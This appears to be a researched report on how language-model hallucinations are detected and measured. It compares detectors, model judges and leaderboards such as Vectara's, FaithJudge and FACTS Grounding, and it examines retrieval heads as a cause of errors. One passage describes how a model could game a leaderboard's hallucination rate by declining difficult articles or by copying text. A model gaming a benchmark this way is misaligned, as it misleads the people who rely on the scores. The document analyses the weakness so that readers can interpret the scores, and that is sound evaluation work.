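The two main versions are now the free HHEM-2.1-Open and the commercial HHEM-2.3. Vectara uses the commercial version for a public leaderboard, where a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Results from one version may not hold for the other. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two. In any length group of one test set, the free version caught at most 37.7% of the unfaithful summaries, and the commercial version caught at least 75.8%. The free version's median score for these summaries was at least 0.643, so more than half of them passed. A higher threshold would have caught more of them but also rejected more faithful summaries. Vectara has an interest in showing that its paid product is better, but it has no obvious reason to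 exaggerate how much the free one misses.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Any of these detectors can judge a whole answer at once or check its claims one by one. Checking claims separately shows which part is wrong, even when a single sentence mixes supported and unsupported material. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview summary in which some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagrees about labor but accepts the point about weather. After a language model splits the sentence into four claims, it is easier to spot the false one, that experts disagree about weather.

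An answer usually counts as faithful only if every claim passes, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of faithful claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of faithful answers with ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce an error that the answer didn't contain. Suppose the answer faithfully reports that "The team moved the workshop to June 19, provided that the city renews the permit". A careless split drops the condition and produces the claim "The team moved the workshop to June 19", which the source doesn't support.

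The evidence on whether splitting text into smaller parts improves accuracy is mixed. *MiniCheck* found that splitting single sentences changed GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered the MiniCheck model's score by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) split whole summaries, which helped several small detectors. The larger AlignScore model rose from 58.3% to 65.2%, and a small MiniCheck model from 62.5% to 68.8%, but a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters fell from 73.5% to 71.2%. Small models probably benefit because they can easily miss one bad claim in a long summary, while larger ones can already handle several claims at once.

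### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can act as the judge without special training. Its prompt contains the source, the answer and instructions such as "decide whether the source supports every statement". The model returns a label, often after writing out its reasoning.

The wording of the instructions can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. Tamber and colleagues gave the same judges three published prompts. With one, the judges gave verdicts on a list of claims, and with the other two, they assessed the whole summary. Depending on the prompt, the average balanced accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, ranged from 67.4% to 75.3%, and that of GPT-4o ranged from 73.0% to 77.4%.

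A prompt can also make the judge apply the wrong standard. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied 900 answers to short questions. People had labelled each answer for factual correctness. Researchers often have a judge compare such answers with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the addition is true, but the reference doesn't support it. Judges prompted to check for support tended to call correct answers like this one hallucinations.

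Switching to a prompt about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels for most pairs of judge and answering model. The seven judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the size of the problem did not depend on capability alone. The reverse mismatch could occur when faithfulness is the goal, since a judge that isn't told how to treat true additions may accept the remark about the June 19 holiday.

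Judges also differ in strictness, so a hallucination rate from a model judge depends partly on which model is used. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a method that also shows the judge human-labelled examples. OpenAI's o3-mini found 52 unfaithful answers, Llama 4 Maverick found 71, and Gemini 2.0 Flash itself found 31. Gemini also found fewer errors in o3-mini's answers than o3-mini did (29 against 64), so its low count wasn't simply due to bias towards its own answers.

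### How the methods compare

Tamber and colleagues tested fine-tuned detectors and model judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. From AggreFact, which combines earlier datasets, they used the summaries by older models such as BART and PEGASUS. From RAGTruth, they used the article summaries, written by six models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. They left out RAGTruth's other two tasks, answering questions from passages and describing businesses from structured data. The other two sets were meeting summaries from TofuEval and the summaries in *FaithBench*.

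| Balanced accuracy (%) | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large), by claim | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck (7B), whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

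GPT-4o had the highest average of any method with any prompt, at 77.4%. Larger models generally did better, but HHEM-2.1-Open, with only 110 million parameters, beat several judges many times its size. Its score on RAGTruth's test summaries was modest, even though its training data included part of RAGTruth.

Methods that used no labelled examples scored at most 68.8% on FaithBench. Without FaithBench, GPT-4o's average would rise to 82.4%, so the overall figures depend a good deal on that one dataset.

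### What FaithBench measures

FaithBench contains 75 articles (66 in an earlier version of the paper), each with ten summaries written by ten different models. The summaries come from the collection behind Vectara's leaderboard. The researchers chose difficult ones because they saw little point in paying experts to label errors that software could already find. They ran five detectors over the summaries (two Google models, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges) and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries.

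This selection almost guarantees lower scores. If a researcher keeps only the summaries on which two detectors disagree, exactly one detector is right about each summary, so their accuracies on this set must average 50%, however good they are elsewhere. With five detectors and a rule that lets in some undisputed summaries, the average need not be exactly 50%, but the selection still lowers the scores. In the original tests, no detector had a balanced accuracy above 58%.

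The selection may also lower the FaithBench scores of the detectors used in it, as Tamber and colleagues point out. These include HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with one of its prompts, but not o3-mini. FaithBench is useful for testing whether a new detector can handle cases that older ones got wrong, but a score of 68.8% on it doesn't mean that a detector would misjudge almost a third of everyday summaries.

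Human annotators marked the doubtful passages in each summary and gave each one a label:

- Unwanted: the passage contradicts the article, or adds something that is neither in the article nor true.
- Benign: the article doesn't support the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would probably accept or welcome it.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

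A summary with no marked passages is labeled Consistent. In a summary of the workshop transcript, mentioning a move to a bigger hall would be labeled Unwanted, and the remark about the federal holiday would be labeled Benign. Both are errors under the strict definition of faithfulness.

Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries alone and then discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, which is no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for telling Consistent summaries from Unwanted ones, but it was only 0.58 when Questionable labels counted as a separate category and Benign summaries counted as Consistent. So the annotators agreed fairly well about clear contradictions and inventions, but much less about how far a summary may go beyond its source.

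Counting the two middle labels, Benign and Questionable, as hallucinations also changes which models look faithful. On the difficult articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, at 49.2% of summaries, when only Unwanted content counted. When Benign and Questionable content counted too, its rate on the same articles was 83.6% and it tied for seventh, evidently because it added a lot of true background information.

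Detectors' scores also depend on this choice. The original tests counted Questionable summaries as unfaithful and Benign ones as faithful. Tamber and colleagues left out both groups, which made the test easier to interpret but removed many of the cases that people disagree on.

### FaithJudge shows the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve model judges by giving them human annotations. When their method, FaithJudge, assesses a summary, the prompt also contains the other nine summaries of the same article, the passages that annotators marked in them, the labels, and the relevant parts of the article.

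With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, and GPT-4o's to 79.5%. The detailed results for o3-mini show what the 84.0% consists of:

| Human label | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |

The judge accepted 176 of 203 Consistent summaries (86.7%) and caught 322 of 396 Unwanted ones, which contain clear errors (81.3%). The average of the two rates is 84.0%. The judge accepted most Benign summaries and was split on Questionable ones, but the average excludes both groups. In a separate test that counted both as unfaithful, FaithJudge scored 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without examples.

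Giving the judge more examples made it catch more unfaithful summaries, probably in part because several models make the same errors. If an article is easy to misread and an annotator has already marked the misreading in one summary, the judge only has to recognise it in the next. The improvement is useful, but it isn't evidence that the judge has become better at checking an article it has no examples for.

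FaithJudge needs several human-labeled summaries of each new article before it can assess another summary of that article. A leaderboard can collect these labels once and reuse the same articles for each new model. But a hospital or law firm that wants to check summaries of documents that arrived this morning must first have people label some of those summaries.

### Detectors that explain their verdicts

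A checker that only labels a claim "unsupported" leaves the user to find the problem. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a detector with 8 billion parameters that writes an explanation along with its verdict.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, wrote the reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each existing training example. Examples were discarded if the verdict was wrong, or if the explanation didn't make the smaller model more confident of the correct label. A further filter kept the examples varied. About 28,000 of 52,000 remained for training.

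The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. FaithLens earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led a weaker, untrained model to the correct verdict. The last reward is a practical way to measure whether an explanation is useful, but the weaker model might reach the correct verdict just because the explanation states it, even if the explanation gives no evidence from the source.

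Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on twelve datasets, eleven of them from LLM-AggreFact. Its average macro-F1 was 86.4, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 gives faithful and unfaithful items equal weight, but it also depends on how many of the items a detector flags as unfaithful really are, so these figures aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

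GPT-4.1 gave FaithLens's explanations an average grade of 90.4 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's an average of 94.4. When people compared 120 explanations, FaithLens beat GPT-4o on helpfulness in 43% of cases and lost in 13%, though GPT-4o's explanations were somewhat easier to read. Training FaithLens to explain its verdicts also seems to have improved the verdicts slightly, since removing the explanation reward lowered the detection score from 86.4 to 85.7.

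### Newer judges and the quality of the labels

The judges in Tamber and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved since. On the FaithLens test sets, GPT-4o scored 76.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. The 68.8% on FaithBench is therefore a poor guide to how well current models judge faithfulness.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on several benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation, including a new one, TRIVIA+, with unusually long source texts. A basic model judge was competitive with more specialised detectors, and all the methods had plenty of room for improvement.

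*GauntletScore* (November 2026) combines several of the approaches above. It breaks a claim into parts and asks more than one model a specific question about each part, so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single judgment. It matched the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact. Its researchers fixed the system before testing and ran each test claim only once, so they probably didn't tune it to the test. They also point out that the leading detectors perform unevenly. The six systems with the highest averages on the public leaderboard score only 63.9 to 67.8 on one of its sets, which contains summaries of full-length news articles.

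Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, in which case a detector is marked wrong for a correct judgment. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their test data because an earlier study had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

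## How often do models misstate a text they are given, and can the rates be trusted?

Public leaderboards use detectors to estimate how often each model misstates a source text, and their results differ widely. In August 2025, the best models on Vectara's leaderboard had errors in fewer than 1% of their summaries. In November, after Vectara had changed the articles, Google's new Gemini 3 Pro had errors in 13.6%. On Google's own benchmark, the same model failed 31% of requests. These figures come from different source texts, tasks and detectors, and the detectors also make mistakes.

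### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives every model the same articles and prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary, at most 20% as long as the original, that uses only the passage and draws no inferences. HHEM then passes or fails each summary. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that fail, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely wrong.

The prompt also tells the model to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if, for example, the passage is unreadable or has too little content. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes a separate answer rate, the percentage of articles the model summarised.

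The hallucination rate and the answer rate each mean little without the other, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles. Suppose a model would make errors on 50 of 100 difficult articles and on 18 of 900 easy ones. If it summarises everything, its hallucination rate is 6.8%. If it declines all the difficult articles, that rate falls to 2.0% and its answer rate falls to 90%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. The same model could decline 50 of the difficult articles, lower its hallucination rate to 4.5% and still qualify.

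Copying is another safe strategy, since a model that only repeated parts of the article would technically never hallucinate, as Tamber and colleagues point out. Vectara's prompt limits the length of a summary, but the hallucination rate doesn't depend on whether the summary includes the important points.

The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* dates from 2023 and used about 1,000 articles, mostly from news sites and Wikipedia. Half of them had no more than about 217 words, and a quarter had no more than 42, which is roughly two sentences. Models eventually became too good at summarizing these articles for the test to separate them. On August 12, 2025, the best models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 0.9%, or about six to nine bad summaries per 1,000 articles.

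The replacement, launched in November 2025, has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One example is a page from a technical manual on how the voltages on a chip's pins set the order in which a device tries its start-up methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%, was outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The launch scores do not cover models released in 2026.

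The jump from under 1% to 3.3% doesn't mean that models got worse, because the articles are now longer and harder, and Vectara also changed the prompt and apparently the detector. According to Tamber and colleagues, the old leaderboard used the free HHEM-2.1-Open. In Vectara's own comparison, that detector caught less than half as many unfaithful summaries as the commercial version, so switching detectors could have doubled some models' rates even if their summaries had stayed the same.

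Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it offered both to readers at the end of its announcement. It therefore has an interest in showing that hallucinations are common, but no obvious reason to favour one large developer over another. The secrecy of the articles is a more practical problem because it prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's verdicts, although it also makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

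Those verdicts matter most for the models with the lowest hallucination rates. If HHEM wrongly rejected 3% of faithful summaries, a model whose summaries were all faithful would get a hallucination rate of 3%, only 0.3 percentage points below the leader's 3.3%.

### Counting answers or counting claims

Vectara counts answers, but a hallucination rate can also count claims. In HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims that their judge could extract and verify. (Their coding questions are an exception, since the judge assesses those answers whole.)

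The two kinds of rate can look very different for the same model. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error among n claims is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of its claims right would make at least one error in about 18% of answers containing 20 claims (1 − 0.99²⁰). The figure would be 4.9% for answers with 5 claims and 39.5% for answers with 50.

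Errors often occur together, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get several claims wrong at once. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 20 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, the claim-level error rate is 1%. The share of unfaithful answers is 20% if each error falls in a different answer, but only 1% if all the errors fall in the same one.

The formula can also convert an answer-level rate into a claim-level one. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries contained 20 claims each and its errors were independent, its 13.6% rate on Vectara's leaderboard would correspond to about one wrong claim in 137. That rate is much lower, but someone who plans to forward a summary without checking it still needs the answer-level rate.

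### Why did reasoning models do badly?

Many of the models above 10% on Vectara's new leaderboard are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This pattern has several possible explanations.

One is that these models draw conclusions the passage doesn't state. Developers train them to solve problems, which often requires going beyond the given text. A summary of the workshop transcript might say that the team moved the date because the projector was away. That is a plausible guess, but Ben never gives that reason.

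Another possibility is that they write longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Vectara records the average length of each model's summaries, so it could compare models at similar lengths.

The detector, HHEM, could also be wrong. A summary that combines facts from distant parts of an article may be correct but hard for HHEM to verify. If reasoning models combine facts this way more often, HHEM will reject more of their faithful summaries.

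In its announcement, Vectara notes the pattern but doesn't test any of these explanations. Evidence from other benchmarks makes it doubtful that reasoning itself is the cause. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini came last of nine models in the first version of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark described below, but in the latest version reasoning models are at both ends of the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are last. Fan and colleagues found that turning on reasoning reduced hallucinations on HalluHard, though more reasoning effort didn't always help further. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is the right kind of test, but HalluHard's questions come without a source text, so the result may not hold for summaries.

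### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding covers more than summaries. It has 1,719 human-written requests, half of them private, and each comes with a document and an instruction to use only that document. In one example, the user provides a document about robots that clean skyscraper windows and asks how they work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. An answer passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support.

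The judges also check whether each answer properly addresses the request. In the first version, Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer only if all three judges agreed that it failed to do so. The disqualifications lowered each model's score, averaged across the judges, by at most 2.9 points, but they moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

On 450 answers that people had labelled, each judge agreed with the human label 67% to 70% of the time. This is little or no better than always choosing the more common label, which would have scored about 67%, since the published error rates imply that two-thirds of the answers had that label.

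The three judges in the first version were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each using the best of seven prompts. They differed a lot in strictness. On a human-labelled test set, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 56% of the unfaithful answers and rejected 5% of the faithful ones, while GPT-4o accepted 32% and rejected 17%. On the public requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers scored 88.4% with Gemini as the judge and 72.7% with GPT-4o, before any disqualifications.

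Averaging the scores of several judge models reduces the influence of any one judge, including its bias towards its own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

The second version, which Cheng and colleagues described in December 2025, uses the same requests but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly different prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were too close to rank, since each score has a margin of error of about two points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-4.1 45.6%, o3 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%.

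The two models used as judges ranked second and third. If each favoured its own answers by about three points, as the earlier judges did, its average score would rise by only about 1.6 points, because the other judge's ratings make up half of that average. That could change the order of the three models scoring around 69%, but it couldn't explain a lead of more than seven points over Claude Opus 4.5. A judge's preference for all models from its own developer would be harder to rule out.

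Changing the judges made a much bigger difference. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores on the benchmark, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the first version. In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.6 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.4 points lower. The requests hadn't changed, so most of the drop probably comes from the new judges and their prompt. Comparing an old score with a new one would wrongly suggest that these models had become much less faithful.

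### The FaithJudge leaderboard

Tamber and colleagues also run a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, a method in which a model sees human-labelled answers to a task before it assesses a new answer to the same task. The leaderboard's 511 tasks involve summarising articles from FaithBench and RAGTruth, answering questions from retrieved passages, and describing businesses from structured data. Answers that don't properly do the task count as hallucinations.

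For the RAGTruth tasks, Tamber and colleagues kept only sources on which at least one of the original models had hallucinated, and FaithBench's articles are deliberately difficult. The leaderboard's rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on ordinary documents.

The judge is strict. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, a news article says that a Chinese factory makes a "reportedly carcinogenic" chemical, and Grok 3's summary calls it "carcinogenic". The article says no casualties or leaks were reported after an earlier explosion, and the summary says there were none. The judge also flagged the summary for describing the plant as moving from Xiamen, when the authorities had only planned to put it there. The first two changes make the article's claims more certain, and the third suggests that a factory once operated in Xiamen. All three are real errors, but the summary counts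 as one failure, just as it would if it had invented a death toll.

An early version of the leaderboard shows how much a model's rate depends on the task:

| Answers judged unfaithful | FaithBench summaries (of 72) | RAGTruth summaries (of 150) | Questions (of 139) | Business descriptions (of 150) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 7.63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10.18% |
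| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 | 14.87% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 15.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 13 | 19 | 16.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 | 28.38% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 25% of the time on FaithBench articles and 0.7% on questions, so its overall rate of 7.63% describes neither task well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most failures of all twelve models on RAGTruth summaries but the fourth fewest on business descriptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, ranked above GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only five or six answers out of 511.

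In later results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of the models listed, at 6.26%, compared with 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.78% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 11.94% for GPT-4.1.

### Where the leaderboards disagree

The table below gives FACTS Grounding scores as failure rates, so lower is better in every column. A dash means the results discussed above don't include that model.

| Failure rate (%) | Vectara, November 2025 | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
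|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 6.65 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 6.26 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 | over 10 | – | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6 | – | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10 | – | 38.2 |
| Grok 4 | over 10 | – | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 11.94 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 10 | 9.78 | – |

GPT-4.1 failed on about one answer in eight in FaithJudge's tasks and on more than half in FACTS Grounding. FACTS Grounding asks for long answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong, and its judges aren't given human-labelled examples. Gemini 3 Pro is among the four best models on FACTS Grounding but outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. The two leaderboards include different sets of models, so a lower rank doesn't prove that the tests disagree about any particular pair. But buyers who check only one leaderboard could easily form different impressions of Gemini 3 Pro, depending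 on which one they check.

Tamber and colleagues compared rankings more directly, using the ten models in FaithBench. They ranked the models by how many of their summaries human annotators had marked, then counted the pairs that each leaderboard put in the opposite order. FaithJudge reversed 6 of the 45 pairs and Vectara's old leaderboard reversed 16. A random order would reverse 22.5 on average, so the old leaderboard was only somewhat better than chance at reproducing the human ranking.

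This comparison favours FaithJudge, which uses the same articles and learns from human annotations of them. Vectara's old ranking came from a much larger and mostly less contentious set, and the models' true order on that set may have been different. The human ranking also changes depending on whether harmless additions count as errors.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If researchers know how often a detector makes each kind of mistake, they can work out how those mistakes change a hallucination rate. Let t be the true share of unfaithful answers, c the share of unfaithful answers that the detector catches, and f the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is then

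r = c × t + f × (1 − t).

On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors (81.3%) and 27 of 203 consistent ones (13.3%). At those rates, if 5% of a model's summaries had errors, FaithJudge would flag about 16.7% of all its summaries (0.813 × 5% + 0.133 × 95%), and about three-quarters of those flagged would be consistent. If 10% had errors, it would flag about 20.1%. Doubling the model's true error rate would therefore raise its reported rate by only 3.4 points.

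False alarms inflate the measured error rate so much because most of the summaries are faithful. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 84% can distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones reasonably well and still greatly overstate the error rate of a model that rarely makes errors.

It is tempting to run the calculation backwards and recover the true rate from the reported one:

t = (r − f) / (c − f).

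For the 6.26% that FaithJudge reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives (0.0626 − 0.133) / (0.813 − 0.133), or about −10%. An error rate can't be negative, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The judge can't be wrongly flagging 13.3% of faithful answers on RAGTruth, which supplies most of the leaderboard's tasks. It flagged only one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 139 answers to questions there, so it made at most one false alarm. A 13.3% false-alarm rate on every task would keep any model from scoring much below 13.3% overall, but that rate comes from FaithBench, whose articles are unusually hard to judge. A detector's mistakes on them aren't a guide to its mistakes elsewhere.

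FACTS Grounding has the same problem. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report for the new judges imply the following results on 320 answers labelled by people:

| | Faithful answers rejected (of 252) | Unfaithful answers accepted (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 22 |

If the judges made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all faithful would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the highest possible score and wouldn't mean that it fails a quarter of the time. But a model whose answers were all unfaithful would score about 42%, and o3 and o4-mini scored lower, at 36.2% and 29.3%. Disqualifications for not addressing the request could explain part of this gap. Still, neither model is at all likely to have been unfaithful in every answer, so these error rates don't carry over to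 the leaderboard either.

A usable correction needs human labels for a random sample of the answers being scored, ideally from each model, because some models' answers are harder to judge than others'. This is expensive for a leaderboard with more than a hundred models. But a law firm that wants to know how often one model misstates the firm's contracts could check a few hundred answers by hand, and the result would be more informative than any of the published rates.

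### Is this only a test of following instructions?

Fan and colleagues object to testing for hallucination by checking whether a model stays within a source text. They argue that the result depends heavily on how well the model obeys an instruction to use only that text, so it may not be a clean measure of the model's tendency to hallucinate. They prefer to test whether a model can back up its claims with real citations.

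The objection is strongest for true additions. A model that adds that June 19 is a federal holiday has ignored an instruction, but it hasn't misread the transcript or made anything up. With a different prompt, the remark might be welcome. A leaderboard that counts it as a hallucination is partly measuring how well models follow instructions.

But users often need the model to stay within the text. Someone who missed the meeting and reads about the holiday in a summary may assume that Ana and Ben discussed it. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about termination needs the terms of that contract, and she could make a serious mistake if she takes a sentence about what such contracts usually say for one of them. It makes little difference to these readers whether the model was unable to stay within the text or was able to but didn't.

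The objection is also weak for contradictions, such as "The workshop stays on June 12", which is wrong under any reasonable instruction. Vectara, FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding all combine contradictions and unsupported additions into one rate. Reporting them separately would let readers decide how much weight to give each.

Vectara's prompt also forbids inference. "The workshop will take place a week later than planned" follows from the transcript and is faithful to it, but a model that writes it has broken the rule. HHEM compares only the summary with the article, so it may well accept the sentence. Vectara therefore scores models by a different standard from the one in its prompt, and a model that avoids inference may get no credit for doing so.

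## Why does a model depart from a text in front of it, and what reduces this?

A hallucination rate measures how often a model departs from its source text, but not why. Researchers have studied three causes that can arise with any source. The model may fail to find the relevant passage, it may favor what it learned in training over the passage, or its training may have rewarded correct answers regardless of how it reached them. Long, noisy and multi-turn sources add other problems. For example, the model may spread its attention over more text, make plausible guesses about what a speaker meant, or rely on its own earlier replies.

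The strongest evidence for a cause comes from interventions, in which researchers change something in the model, its training or the source and measure whether errors become more common. A correlation is weaker evidence, because a pattern inside a model that tends to accompany errors may cause them, result from them or share a cause with them.

### Failing to fetch the passage

A model reads the earlier text through many attention heads at once, each of which weights the text differently. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy words from the source into the answer. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. One hidden sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

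Suppose that the model writes "sandwich" in its answer. If a head is giving more attention to "sandwich" in the hidden sentence than to any other token, it counts as having copied that token. Its retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies:

retrieval score = tokens copied from the hidden sentence / tokens in the hidden sentence

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of a sentence's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They ran about 600 of these tests on each model and called a head a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

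The researchers then switched off 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, and every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. With only some of the retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich from the hidden sentence but leave out the park. With all of them off, it still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

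Disabling retrieval heads also hurts performance on more ordinary questions. On questions about recent news articles, which the model couldn't have known from training, its score fell by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Disabling the heads made little difference when the model answered general-knowledge questions directly, presumably because it relied on what it had learned in training.

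These interventions show that models need retrieval heads to copy from a source, but not that everyday errors happen because these heads fail. The evidence for that is mostly correlational. Wu and colleagues found that when undamaged models invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, as such heads tend to do when there is nothing to copy. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) reports a similar pattern, often in the heads that copy most. But the pattern could be a result of the error, because a model that has already begun an invented answer is writing words that aren't in the source, which leaves nothing for these heads to copy.

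Sometimes the heads were active but copied from the wrong place. That could produce the answer "The workshop stays on June 12", since June 12 also appears in the transcript.

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) also found that disabling retrieval heads hurt performance more than disabling random ones. It then tested whether versions of Llama 3 trained on different synthetic data did better when they had the expected retrieval heads. The correlation was strong on one set of questions (0.75) and weak on another (0.22), so having the expected heads doesn't guarantee a good answer.

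The retrieval score also counts only verbatim copying. "The workshop will take place a week later than planned" is faithful to the transcript but copies neither date. *DySCO* (2026) therefore uses heads chosen by how much attention they give to relevant passages in realistic tasks. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads again at each step. When the model needs information from the source, the method shows it only the parts those heads attend to.

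### Training with the heads switched off

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, linked retrieval heads more directly to faithfulness. They had Llama 2 models write paragraph-length answers from retrieved documents. The more retrieval heads they disabled, the less faithful the answers became, while disabling other heads had no significant effect. Disabling retrieval heads produced errors similar to those the models normally make, most often incomplete answers, followed by fabrications.

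They used this to produce realistic training examples by disabling the top 100 retrieval heads and collecting the unfaithful answers that resulted. They then trained a model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each preceded by a marker showing which kind it was, so that the model could write either kind on demand. When the model answers a real question, the method favours words that are likelier after the "faithful" marker than after the "unfaithful" one.

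MiniCheck, the trained detector, scored the results. With the new method, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 82.4 for faithfulness across five datasets, compared with 73.0 after ordinary training on good answers and 82.3 for GPT-4o. On the one dataset where the researchers counted how many of the reference answer's claims a model covered, the new method scored 42.1, ordinary training 47.9 and GPT-4o 59.0. Some of the improvement in faithfulness may therefore come from leaving out claims.

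Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal answers over those they gave with retrieval heads disabled. On a collection of long-document tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 46.4 to 48.7. The same training with other heads disabled raised it to 47.2, so about a third of the gain was not specific to retrieval heads.

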